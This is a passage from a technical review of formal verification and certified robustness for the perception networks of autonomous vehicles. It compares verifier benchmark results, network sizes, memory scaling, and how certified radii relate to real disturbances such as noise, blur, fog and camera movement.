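One property allowed every pixel to change by a fraction of its value. The other allowed randomly chosen horizontal lines to darken, imitating the black lines that appear when the sonar leaves the water in a storm. Attacks on the first property produced 1,017 training images, and attacks on the second produced 1,462. A third set of 151 images contained adversarial patches made for another detector, YOLOv5. The table shows the share of objects found and the number of false boxes after 15 more training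 passes.

| Test images | Original | Retrained on pixel noise | Retrained on dark lines | Retrained on patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82%, 76 false | 54%, 15 false | 53%, 24 false | 39%, 4 false |
| Recorded at the surface | 59%, 28 false | 37%, 0 false | 36%, 0 false | 30%, 0 false |
| Stormy | 74%, 143 false | 53%, 32 false | 56%, 46 false | 42%, 18 false |

Aubard's team consider the retrained detectors more reliable because they produce far fewer false boxes, but they also lose a quarter to a half of the detections, which would be unacceptable for driving. Average precision, which covers all confidence thresholds, rose in seven of the nine comparisons and fell in one. The retrained detectors may therefore mostly be assigning lower confidence scores, in which case lowering the threshold would recover some of the lost objects.

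The gains in robustness were small. With pixel noise, the mean change at which the attack succeeded rose from 1.07% to 1.57% of a pixel's value, a gain of only twice the search's resolution of 0.25 percentage points. With dark lines, the mean rose from 7.0% to 9.7% darkening, but the lines in real storm data are completely black.

Even these gains may be partly an artefact. The search skips objects that the detector misses on the unperturbed image, so if retraining stopped the detector from predicting its least certain boxes, its average score would improve even if it became no more robust on the remaining objects.

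### A navigation network that could not be verified

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues at Maynooth University aimed to design a network to be robust and then prove that it was. They built a track from Lego road plates and took 385 images with a small robot car. Their network takes a 112 × 112 grey image and returns the x and y coordinates of the centre of the track. It has about 234,000 parameters, two convolutional layers with max pooling, and a tanh function at the output. The property to be proven requires both coordinates to stay within a tolerance δ when every pixel may change by up to ε.

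The team trained one version normally and another with a differentiable logic, which turns a logical condition into an extra loss term. At each training step, an attack searched for the perturbation that most violated the condition, and the loss penalised that violation. The second version satisfied the condition far more often in tests and made better predictions on attacked images.

Verification then failed for both versions. The team found α,β-CROWN unsuitable for networks that output coordinates unless they modified it. They also tried DNNV, a common interface to several verifiers, but managed to install only four of them. Two did not support the network's operations, one stopped with an error, and the fourth returned "unknown". NNV did produce bounds, shown here in pixels for one image:

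| Limit on each pixel | Ordinary training, x and y | Training with the condition, x and y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9–107, 19–97 | 8–107, 15–97 |
| 0.01 | 1–112, 1–112 | 1–112, 1–112 |

At the smaller limit, which is a quarter of a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the bounds already allow the track's centre to be almost anywhere across the image. Bukhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. But the bounds could be equally wide for a stable network, and only a successful attack would show that this one is sensitive.

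The extra loss term did not tighten the bounds. This is expected, because the term penalises violations found by an attack, not the width of the bounds. An interval loss would address that width directly, and average pooling would remove one source of looseness.

Some of the software problems have since eased. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN now supports max pooling and tanh, and it was included in a 2026 benchmark of convolutional networks that predict a number instead of a class.

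### Can a verifiable network be accurate enough to drive?

Whether developers need certified training depends mainly on the perturbation. For brightness, contrast or blur, they may not. Brückner's 128 × 128 runway detector had a mean average precision of 98.8% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and average pooling was the only choice made in its layers to help verification. Whether a detector for crowded streets would lose as little accuracy is untested, but nothing in the runway results suggests a large loss.

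For independent changes to every pixel, the evidence suggests that certified training is not worth the lost accuracy. Certified classifiers lose a lot of accuracy even on small photographs with one object each. A street detector has a deeper network, so intervals widen through more layers, and its training loss sums hundreds of worst cases. The lost accuracy also affects every drive, whereas the proof helps only when a perturbation would otherwise have caused an error. If certified training raised the share of missed pedestrians from 5% to 15%, perturbations would have to make the ordinary detector miss at least another 10% of pedestrians for certified training to be worthwhile.

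Supporters of certified training can fairly reply that the certified network need not be the vehicle's only detector. The vehicle could also run an ordinary detector and keep every box that either one reports, just as it could with separate camera and lidar detectors. It would then be acceptable for the certified network to miss objects, but nearly every box it reported would have to be correct, because the vehicle would also act on the false ones.

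## Competition benchmarks compared with the networks in vehicles

The annual verification competition is the best available measure of what current tools can do. The organisers run every tool on machines of equal cost, and a wrong answer loses as many points as 15 correct ones earn. Ladner and colleagues report on 13 tools and 30 benchmarks in 2026. Five of the benchmarks are useful for comparison because each resembles a vehicle's perception network in some respect, such as its task, parameter count or image size, though none does in every respect.

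### What the tools proved and refuted

Each cell gives the numbers of problems proven, refuted by a counterexample, and left undecided. The competition tables do not separate timeouts from errors and "unknown" answers, so the last number includes all three. A dash means the tool did not take part or settled nothing.

| | Yolo | CCTSDB-YOLO | Collins Aerospace | Traffic signs | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
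| Problems | 72 | 39 | 6 | 45 | 18 |
| Average time limit | 5 min | 6 min | 1 hour | 8 min | 20 min |
| α,β-CROWN | 66 / 0 / 6 | 11 / 28 / 0 | 0 / 6 / 0 | 0 / 36 / 9 | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| Vibecheck | 64 / 0 / 8 | 11 / 28 / 0 | 0 / 6 / 0 | 0 / 22 / 23 | 16 / 0 / 2 |
| PyRAT | 50 / 0 / 22 | 11 / 28 / 0 | 0 / 6 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 44 | 15 / 0 / 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 64 / 0 / 8 | – | – | – | 15 / 0 / 3 |
| NNV | – | 11 / 28 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 4 | – | – |
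| n2v | – | – | 0 / 6 / 0 | – | – |
| SuperSimple | 8 / 0 / 64 | – | – | – | – |

The **Yolo** benchmark uses the scaled-down YOLOv2 with 52 × 52 pixel images, and its property only requires that at least one raw box still detects the object. Nearly all of α,β-CROWN's proofs took less than 7 seconds, but no tool settled the last six problems, even with about five minutes for each. This jump in running time is typical of branch and bound, which finishes quickly when the first bounds are almost tight enough and can run almost indefinitely when they are not. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that doesn't branch, proved only eight problems and took about two minutes for each.

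The proofs look reliable because Vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved the same 64 of α,β-CROWN's 66 problems. Their relevance to a camera is less clear because the competition report doesn't give the perturbation radius. The report also has no usable parameter count for this network. Its summary table lists 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 free input values, which cannot describe a single network with 8,112 input values. These ranges nearly match the row for a set of database and video-streaming networks.

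CCTSDB-YOLO is the easiest of the detection benchmarks to verify. Its two networks have about 100,000 parameters, and only two input values can vary. Four tools settled all 39 problems and agreed on how many properties were true and how many were false. More than two thirds were false, so the detectors often fail on this benchmark.

The **Collins Aerospace** benchmark is the only one of the five with an input as large as a practical detector's. It has 1.2 million free input values, which matches a 640 × 640 colour image, and 1.8 million parameters, about as many as the smallest YOLOv5. Four tools solved all six problems, each time by finding a counterexample. Finding one only requires running the network on well-chosen images, and checking it takes a single run. These results therefore show that tools can find counterexamples at this size, but whether they can also prove properties remains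 open.

The traffic-sign benchmark has three binarised networks that classify German road signs. Most of their weights are limited to −1 and 1, which suits low-power computers in vehicles. Two of the networks classify more than 95% of the test signs correctly and the third 82%. The benchmark tests nine images at five radii each, and no tool proved any of the 45 resulting properties. If the problems are listed in order of radius, as the pattern of results suggests, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all nine images at radii of 5 grey levels or more, for eight images at 3 grey levels, and for one image at 1 grey level.

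Binarised networks need little computation to run, but they are not easy to verify, partly because they use a sign function, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. If a neuron's input ranges from −0.01 to 0.5, the usual linear bounds on a ReLU are off by at most about 0.01. The sign function jumps from −1 to 1 over the same range, so the verifier has to allow for both values and everything in between.

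A property can count as proven even if another tool found a violation. In a benchmark for an adaptive cruise controller, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of 50 properties and refuted 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17, so at least one property must count as both proven and violated. This is probably because of a rule introduced in 2026. A counterexample that misses the required output by no more than 0.0001 earns full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a tool that proved the property. Differences this small can come from floating-point rounding, which the proofs mostly ignore.

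### Why a network with 138 million parameters can be verified

Of the networks in this comparison that a tool has verified, the image classifier VGG16 has by far the most parameters. It takes 224 × 224 colour images, or 150,528 input values. In the 18 problems, the changes to the image range from a single pixel to every value.

One changed pixel affects only the neurons whose filters cover it. In VGG16, that is a patch of 3 × 3 positions out of 224 × 224 after the first convolution, and 5 × 5 after the second. The patch covers most of the feature map by the last convolutions, but those maps are small. In total, a single pixel can influence at most about 420,000 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs, or 3%. The others keep the values they have on the recorded image, so the verifier can treat them as constants. Many of the 3% will also be stable if the pixel changes only slightly.

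Most of VGG16's parameters matter little for verification because they feed few ReLUs. The first fully connected layer has 103 million parameters but feeds only 4,096 ReLUs. The first convolution feeds 3.2 million ReLUs with fewer than 2,000 parameters, because it applies the same filters at every position.

α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the problems in about 9 to 26 seconds each. The other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds, close to the limit. The network was the same in every case, so the hundredfold difference must come from the image and the perturbation. The slow problems are probably those in which the most pixels vary, although the competition report doesn't list the number for each problem.

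Since α,β-CROWN proved all 18, at least one of its proofs covers a perturbation of the whole image. The significance of this result depends on the radius, which the report again does not give. If the radius is small enough that no ReLU switches between active and inactive, verifying even a very large network requires no branching.

### A verifier written with a coding agent

Vibecheck came second in the main track with 2,278.6 of a possible 2,400 points, behind α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0 and ahead of PyRAT's 1,813.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. None of Vibecheck's answers counted as wrong, compared with one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT.

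The result suggests that a small team can now build a competitive verifier in months, although Bak, who co-organises the competition and designed the VGG16 benchmark, knows the problem unusually well. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, such as linear bounds with adjustable slopes and reachable sets, with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new".

Faster programming has not yet removed the main obstacle to verifying perception networks. On the five image benchmarks, Vibecheck settled no problem that α,β-CROWN had left undecided, and on Yolo it took 21 to 148 seconds where α,β-CROWN usually needed about two. The difficulty seems to lie in the bounds themselves, because another strong tool should have settled at least a few of the remaining problems if writing the software were the obstacle.

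### What vehicle developers disclose

The most open case is openpilot, whose developer, comma.ai, publishes the weights of its driving model. As documented in 2024, the model receives two consecutive frames from each of two cameras, 20 times a second. Each frame measures 256 × 512 pixels and stores colour at reduced resolution, which gives 196,608 values per frame and 786,432 for all four. The model also receives stored features from about the last five seconds. Its outputs include a planned path, lane lines, road edges and the vehicles ahead.

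In 2021, Tesla described an input of eight 1280 × 960 camera images, 36 times a second. With one raw sensor value per pixel, each set of images contains 9.8 million values. On its website, Tesla described 48 networks that together produced 1,000 separate arrays of predictions at each time step. These figures are out of date, because Tesla has since introduced higher-resolution cameras and moved to a single end-to-end driving network, whose parameter count it has not disclosed.

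Waymo and Mobileye have made public the number of sensors in their systems but not the size of their networks. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidar sensors and 6 radars, and Mobileye's SuperVision has 11 cameras. Waymo says that it trains large models and uses them to teach smaller ones that run in the car, so even a published figure for a large model would not give the size of the network in the car.

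In January 2026, Nvidia released Alpamayo 1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters, mainly as a teacher model from which manufacturers can derive smaller networks. Its size therefore indicates the scale of the research, not of a network in a particular car.

Public detectors give a rough idea of the network sizes that run in real time, although nothing shows that production vehicles use these models. *Model Zoo and Benchmark*, from the documentation of the open-source detection library MMYOLO, lists 1.87 million parameters for YOLOv5-n and 3.16 million for YOLOv8-n, both with 640 × 640 images. *Object Detection*, D-Robotics' table of models for its robot computers, lists YOLOv5 versions with up to 89.0 million parameters. The largest runs at 3.9 frames per second on the company's hardware, compared with 37.2 for the smallest, so a vehicle would need a much faster computer to use it.

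Verifiers have already reached the parameter counts of practical detectors. The SSD and YOLOv3-tiny networks that IoUCert verified have 11.3 and 8.7 million parameters, several times as many as YOLOv5-n. VGG16 has more parameters than the largest YOLOv5.

### The networks side by side

The six-camera row uses the nuScenes research vehicles as a stand-in for a production car because their 1600 × 900 cameras are documented. "Free values" are the input values that vary independently in the verification problem.

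| Network | Parameters | Input values | Free values | Operations per run | Outputs | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition Yolo | No reliable figure | 8,112 | Up to 8,112 | Not given | 21,125 numbers | 1 |
| IoUCert's YOLOv3-tiny | 8.7 million | 49,152 | 1 | Not given | Boxes, one object per image | 1 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | One pixel to whole image | 15.5 billion | 1,000 scores | 1 |
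| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million, no proofs | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| YOLOv5-n, 640 × 640 | 1.87 million | 1.2 million | – | 2.26 billion | 2.1 million numbers | 1 |
| openpilot (2024) | Weights public | 786,432 | – | Not stated | Path, lanes, vehicles ahead | 2 per camera, plus stored features |
| Tesla (2021) | Undisclosed | 9.8 million | – | Undisclosed | 1,000 arrays | Video |
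| Six-camera vehicle | Depends on network | 25.9 million | – | Depends on network | Depends on network | Often several |

The six cameras together produce about 3,200 times as many values as the Yolo benchmark's images and 530 times as many as a 128 × 128 colour image. Vehicles usually shrink or crop their images first, so the network may receive far fewer values. For example, openpilot's image input is only 16 times as large as that of IoUCert's YOLOv3-tiny, and smaller than that of a 640 × 640 detector.

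YOLOv5-n has 1/74 as many parameters as VGG16 but needs about 1/7 as many operations, because a convolutional detector reuses each weight at thousands of positions. It also has 2.1 million outputs, compared with VGG16's 1,000. A property about one object may involve only a few of these outputs, but a proof that includes non-maximum suppression has to consider every candidate box that could interfere.

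The frames column shows that the Yolo and VGG16 proofs each cover a single image. In contrast, openpilot uses stored features, which raise the same problem as the earlier maps in BEVFormer.

### How memory and time grow

Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation through a YOLO network with 640 × 640 images may need more than 5,000 GB of memory. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A linear bound on one neuron has a coefficient for each input value, so an image of this size requires 1,228,800 coefficients, or 4.9 MB at four bytes each. The first layer of a small YOLO network outputs 16 maps of 320 × 320 values, about 1.6 million values, and storing one bound for each takes about 8,000 GB. Intervals for the same layer would fit in 13 MB, but they quickly become too loose to prove anything.

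The memory needed for full linear bounds depends on the number of neurons multiplied by the number of free input values, not on the number of parameters. Doubling the width and height of the image quadruples both the neurons and the free input values, so the bounds need 16 times the memory, even though the convolutional part of the network keeps the same parameters.

Running the competition's Yolo network on 640 × 640 images instead of 52 × 52 ones would take about 23,000 times as much memory. Images from six 1600 × 900 cameras would take about 1.7 million times as much as the 52 × 52 ones, even though the bounds for each camera involve only its own pixels until the network merges the images.

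If only one number varies, such as the brightness, each linear bound needs only one coefficient and a constant. The bounds for the first YOLO layer then fit in about 13 MB, the same as the intervals. This is why IoUCert can handle networks that would be too large to verify if the pixels varied independently. One competition benchmark is a more extreme example, with artificial networks that have up to 67 million parameters and only two inputs. Five tools solved all 32 of its problems.

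A verifier may need much less memory than the 5,000 GB estimate. Neurons in early layers depend on small patches of the image, so most of their coefficients are zero, and the verifier can process the others in batches. The same calculation gives about 1,900 GB for full bounds on VGG16's first layer alone, yet α,β-CROWN proved every VGG16 problem, including at least one with all input values free to vary, on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

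Running time is harder to reduce than memory. Batches lower peak memory use, but the verifier still has to do all the calculations, and branch and bound repeats many of them for each subproblem. A larger graphics card solves each subproblem faster, but the number of subproblems can still grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs that need a split. A verifier for a full-size detector therefore needs bounds tight enough to settle most problems with few or no splits.

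### Two readings of the trend since 2023

The case for optimism is that the verified networks have grown quickly, from single-box detectors to SSD and YOLOv3-tiny. A 640 × 640 detector takes in 25 times as many pixels as IoUCert's 128 × 128 images, an increase that better software and hardware could plausibly handle for perturbations with one parameter.

The competition is also growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that seven tools completed the 2025 evaluation, when VGG16 was still in the extended track. A year later there were 13 tools, and VGG16 was in the main track, which requires votes from at least half the participants. The available machines were the same in both years, so the tools could not rely on newer hardware.

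The benchmarks have changed little. The Yolo, CCTSDB-YOLO and traffic-sign benchmarks date from 2023, and VGG16 from 2022. The benchmarks labelled 2026 include a cruise controller, new properties for the ACAS Xu networks and an updated vehicle-distance benchmark with images of at most 64 × 64 pixels, but no full-size camera network for driving. Participants vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track, and designers simplify networks such as YOLOv2 to suit the tools. A high score is therefore better evidence that a tool can solve the chosen problems than that it can verify the networks in vehicles.

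When each pixel can vary independently, the clearest successes are still at around 10,000 input values. On small photographs with 9,408 values, α,β-CROWN proved 139 of 200 properties and refuted 38. VGG16 is an exception, but how much it matters is unclear until its perturbation radii are known. Liu and colleagues consider formal verification infeasible for full-size YOLO networks, and the Collins Aerospace results contain no proof that contradicts them.

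The optimistic and sceptical readings mostly concern different perturbations. The optimistic reading has better support for changes with one or two parameters, because the memory needed for bounds is no longer multiplied by the size of the input, while the sceptical reading has better support when every pixel can change independently.

A benchmark based on openpilot's published model could test both. It would use a real driving network, with an input smaller than a 640 × 640 detector's and lane lines that are easy to specify. The first problem could fix the stored features and vary only the brightness of the current frames, and later problems could let more pixels vary until the tools fail.

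## What a certified radius means on a high-resolution driving image

How large an image change a certified radius covers depends on the norm, the image size and any resizing before the network. Most radii proven so far correspond to changes too small to see. The limits on brightness or blur look much larger, but they apply to very narrow sets of images.

### Radii in grey levels

The largest white-noise radius that Cohen and colleagues tested on runway images was 0.002, or half a grey level. They verified 97.2% of the boxes at a radius of a tenth of a grey level and none at a quarter. If the network read the camera's pixels directly, the original would be the only image in whole grey levels within any of these radii.

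SegCertify's L2 radius of 0.17 applies to a 1024 × 2048 colour image with 6.3 million values. A change of that size could shift every value by 0.017 grey levels or a single value by 43. Turning a 10 × 10 black patch white changes the image by an L2 distance of 17.3, about 100 times the radius. Even rounding the image to whole grey levels changes it by about 2.8, or 17 times the radius.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a rule for converting between norms. For an image with n values, an L2 certificate of radius r guarantees an L-infinity radius of only r/√n, which gives the 0.017 grey levels above. Conversely, an L-infinity certificate of one grey level guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.004, because an L2 perturbation can fall entirely on one value.

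### Why a brightness limit of 0.1 is not a large radius

A brightness limit of 0.1 allows a change of 25.5 grey levels, 250 times the white-noise radius at which most runway boxes passed. IoUCert verified SSD on 40 of 50 images at this limit. However, the perturbation set is a straight line through a space of 49,152 dimensions, one for each value in the image. The line extends far from the original image, to an L2 distance of 22, but the proof covers only images on the line.

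The line contains only 51 images if values are limited to whole grey levels. If every value could instead change independently by at most one level, there would be about 3⁴⁹¹⁵² images, a number with more than 23,000 digits.

The two kinds of limit therefore cannot be ranked on a single scale. A proof for white noise of 0.1 would also establish the brightness result, because the white-noise set contains the whole line. A proof for white noise of 0.0004 covers only the middle 1/250 of the line, and the brightness proof covers almost none of the white-noise set.

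### What resizing removes

Suppose a vehicle's camera is 1,920 pixels wide and has a 60-degree horizontal view. Its focal length is 960/tan 30° = 1,663 pixels, so a pedestrian 1.7 m tall at a distance of 100 m is 28 pixels tall. When the image is shrunk to a width of 128 pixels, the size IoUCert verified, the pedestrian is less than 2 pixels tall. Each pixel of the small image averages 15 × 15 camera pixels, which is about the area of the whole pedestrian. We could learn very little about whether the network can detect the pedestrian from a proof that its output is stable on this image.

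Brückner and colleagues cropped their images so that the runway was at least 10 pixels in size. In the 128-pixel road image, the pedestrian would reach that size only at a distance of about 19 m. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 28 m to stop, assuming a one-second delay and braking at 7 m/s².

Resizing also makes a small radius more useful, because averaging 225 camera pixels reduces independent sensor noise by a factor of 15. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels falls to about 0.13, and the largest error among 49,152 values is then typically around 0.6 grey levels. An L-infinity radius of one grey level would usually cover that error, but the radii proven for runway boxes are too small to do so.

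### Disturbances on the road

The table converts some common disturbances to L2 distances on a 1024 × 2048 colour image. The disturbance sizes are illustrative assumptions, not measurements from vehicle cameras.

| Disturbance | Assumed change | L2 distance | Multiple of 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Standard deviation of 2 grey levels | 20 | 120 |
| Compression | Typical error of 1% of the brightness range | 25 | 150 |
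| Raindrop or dirt on the lens | Disc 100 pixels wide, 30 grey levels | 18 | 110 |
| Sticker | 10 × 10 pixels, black to white | 17 | 100 |
| Sun glare | 5% of the image, mid-grey to white | 280 | 1,600 |

Distance from the original image is a poor measure of danger. Sensor noise of 2 grey levels puts an image far outside the certified radius, but on average it should barely affect the smoothed model's vote. SegCertify already adds noise with a standard deviation of 64 grey levels to every copy of the image, and the sensor noise raises the total standard deviation by only 0.03 grey levels. A sticker at a similar distance can be much more harmful because an attacker chooses its pattern.

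For stickers, ObjectSeeker's certificates use a suitable set of perturbations, though only for a defended detector. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) addresses the corresponding verification problem. Rain is harder to describe because weather affects both the surroundings and the sensor data (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026). A model of drops on the lens would still leave out reflections on the wet road.

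### Proofs for blur and camera movement

For motion blur, the proven range may already exceed what driving causes. Brückner's blur kernel is 5 pixels wide, which would be 75 pixels on the 1,920-pixel camera. To blur the image that far during a 10-millisecond exposure, the camera would have to turn at about 260 degrees per second. At the strongest blur setting, IoUCert verified 44 to 49 of 50 images for the 128 × 128 YOLOv3-tiny, depending on the direction of the blur. But the kernel blurs the whole image equally, so the proofs do not cover a cyclist who is blurred against a sharp background.

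*veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, used a blur model from the sensor's manufacturer. The model has four parameters: two position offsets, the brightness of the target, and the amount of blur, which depends on manufacturing. Verifiers do not support all of the model's operations, so the team trained a second network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The paper calls the imitation error negligible compared with sensor noise. Strictly, the proof covers only the imitated blur, but the manufacturer can measure its parameters.

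Pixel radii are unsuitable for some disturbances, most clearly camera movement. Turning the 1,920-pixel camera by 0.035 degrees shifts the image by one pixel. At the edge of a lane marking, this may change a pixel's value from 200 to 80. An L-infinity set that includes the shifted image must have a radius of at least 120 grey levels, so it also includes images in which the marking has vanished.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the camera's position and angle. As the camera turns, each pixel takes its value from a different place in the original picture, so its value follows a curve. The method samples the curve and fits straight lines above and below it. It then uses a limit on the curve's slope to move the lines far enough apart to contain every value between the samples. The geometry works for any scene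 if the camera only rotates, but changes in position require a flat subject, such as a traffic sign or a road marking.

Durand's team certified none of the 100 traffic-sign images for any rotation range of 5 degrees or any shift of up to 1 m, although 178 of the checks timed out. This is unsurprising, because the competition's tools had not proven its traffic-sign networks robust to small pixel changes either. For a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible, the team certified 16% of images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

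For comparison, *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) treats a roll of 2 degrees as standard turbulence for an aircraft. The study searched for failures but did not attempt proofs. A gradient-based attack did no better than random search, while a method that explored the whole range of angles found more failures. Surviving a standard attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness to rotation, even when only one angle varies. The Airbus and ONERA team is also working on geometric proofs, and *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) reports faster and more precise certification for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation.

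### Proofs for fog and darkness

*DeepCert* (2021) models haze with a single parameter: x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the colour of the haze. Every pixel fades by the same proportion, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tried a more physical fog formula and abandoned it. It reproduced the fog images of the CARLA driving simulator fairly well, but their steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. They instead rendered each view twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended the two:

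x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

A single number again controls the change to the whole image, but a rendered scene determines the direction of that change. A uniform brightness change could not represent the night images, because headlights brighten about a quarter of the pixels while the rest get darker.

The team used CROWN to bound how far the disturbance shifts the steering on average over a lap. The tolerance was about 0.84 degrees, which translates into a limit in metres that is much easier to judge than a pixel radius. Held for 1.85 seconds at 32 km/h, an error of that size would use up the 0.67 m of free space on either side of the car.

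On a simulated highway, the verifier's results matched the simulated drives in all six cases with a disturbance. On a second road, it did not certify one network in fog and at night, although the car stayed in its lane. The perturbation set let the fog's strength vary independently at each of 133 positions, a harsher condition than in any of the drives.

The most striking result is less convincing than the paper suggests. For a network trained only in clear conditions, the steering error in fog was 0.69 times the tolerance at full strength but 1.01 times at 41% strength. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at 60%. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases. But the car left its lane in drives at full strength, where the calculated error was within the tolerance, so the larger errors at intermediate strengths do not explain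 those failures. It is also unclear how realistic the blended images are, since an equal blend of a day image and a night image looks like a double exposure rather than dusk.

### Are small-radius certificates worth having?

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓ_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend norm-based certificates as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They also prove that if a classifier is both correct and certified on, say, 60% of inputs, no attack within the radius can push its accuracy below 60%. This assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the test images and that no change within the radius alters the true label. A percentage measured on a finite test set also needs a statistical margin.

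Small certificates have at least three practical uses in development, each with its own premise.

After changing a detector, engineers can repeat the old proofs and inspect the images that no longer pass. If they retrained the detector, a lost proof may reflect chance rather than the change they made. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that retraining the same network with a different random seed can greatly change how much of its robustness a verifier can certify. The check is more informative when engineers compress an existing network without retraining it.

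Cohen's runway certificates showed that the detector was least stable far from the runway, and the team suggests adding a safety net or using certified training. Using certificates to find fragile inputs assumes that images with small proven margins are also the first to fail under real disturbances. Engineers can test this by checking whether those images fail more often in fog or noise. Some images may have small proven margins only because the verifier's bounds are loose.

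A certified radius can rule out a class of faults if engineers know the largest change the fault can make to the image. For example, if a new image decoder changes every value by at most half a grey level, an L-infinity certificate of that size would prove that the decoder cannot cause a missed detection on the tested images. The radii proven for runway boxes are still too small for this example, but proofs for some small image classifiers reach one grey level or more.

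Cullen's team doubts that certificates make a system secure. Many certified radii are too small to rule out even changes that people cannot see. An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified with the wrong label. Cullen and colleagues reject the argument that any guarantee is better than none, because the word "guaranteed" can make users neglect other protections. This is a reason to describe certificates more carefully, but it does not rule out using them in development.

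For road safety, the disagreement is about whether robustness to tiny pixel changes carries over to larger, physical ones. Mangal and colleagues cite research in which it sometimes did. Durand and colleagues found the opposite on digits and small photographs, where networks trained against pixel attacks were less robust to several camera movements than to pixel changes. Neither result comes from a road detector, but the second shows that a small-radius certificate cannot replace tests or proofs that use the disturbance itself.

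A manufacturer could measure part of the gap by parking the car in front of a still scene, recording a few thousand frames, resizing them as the network does, and counting how many fall within the certified radius of the first frame. If few do, the certificate does not cover even the camera's own noise.
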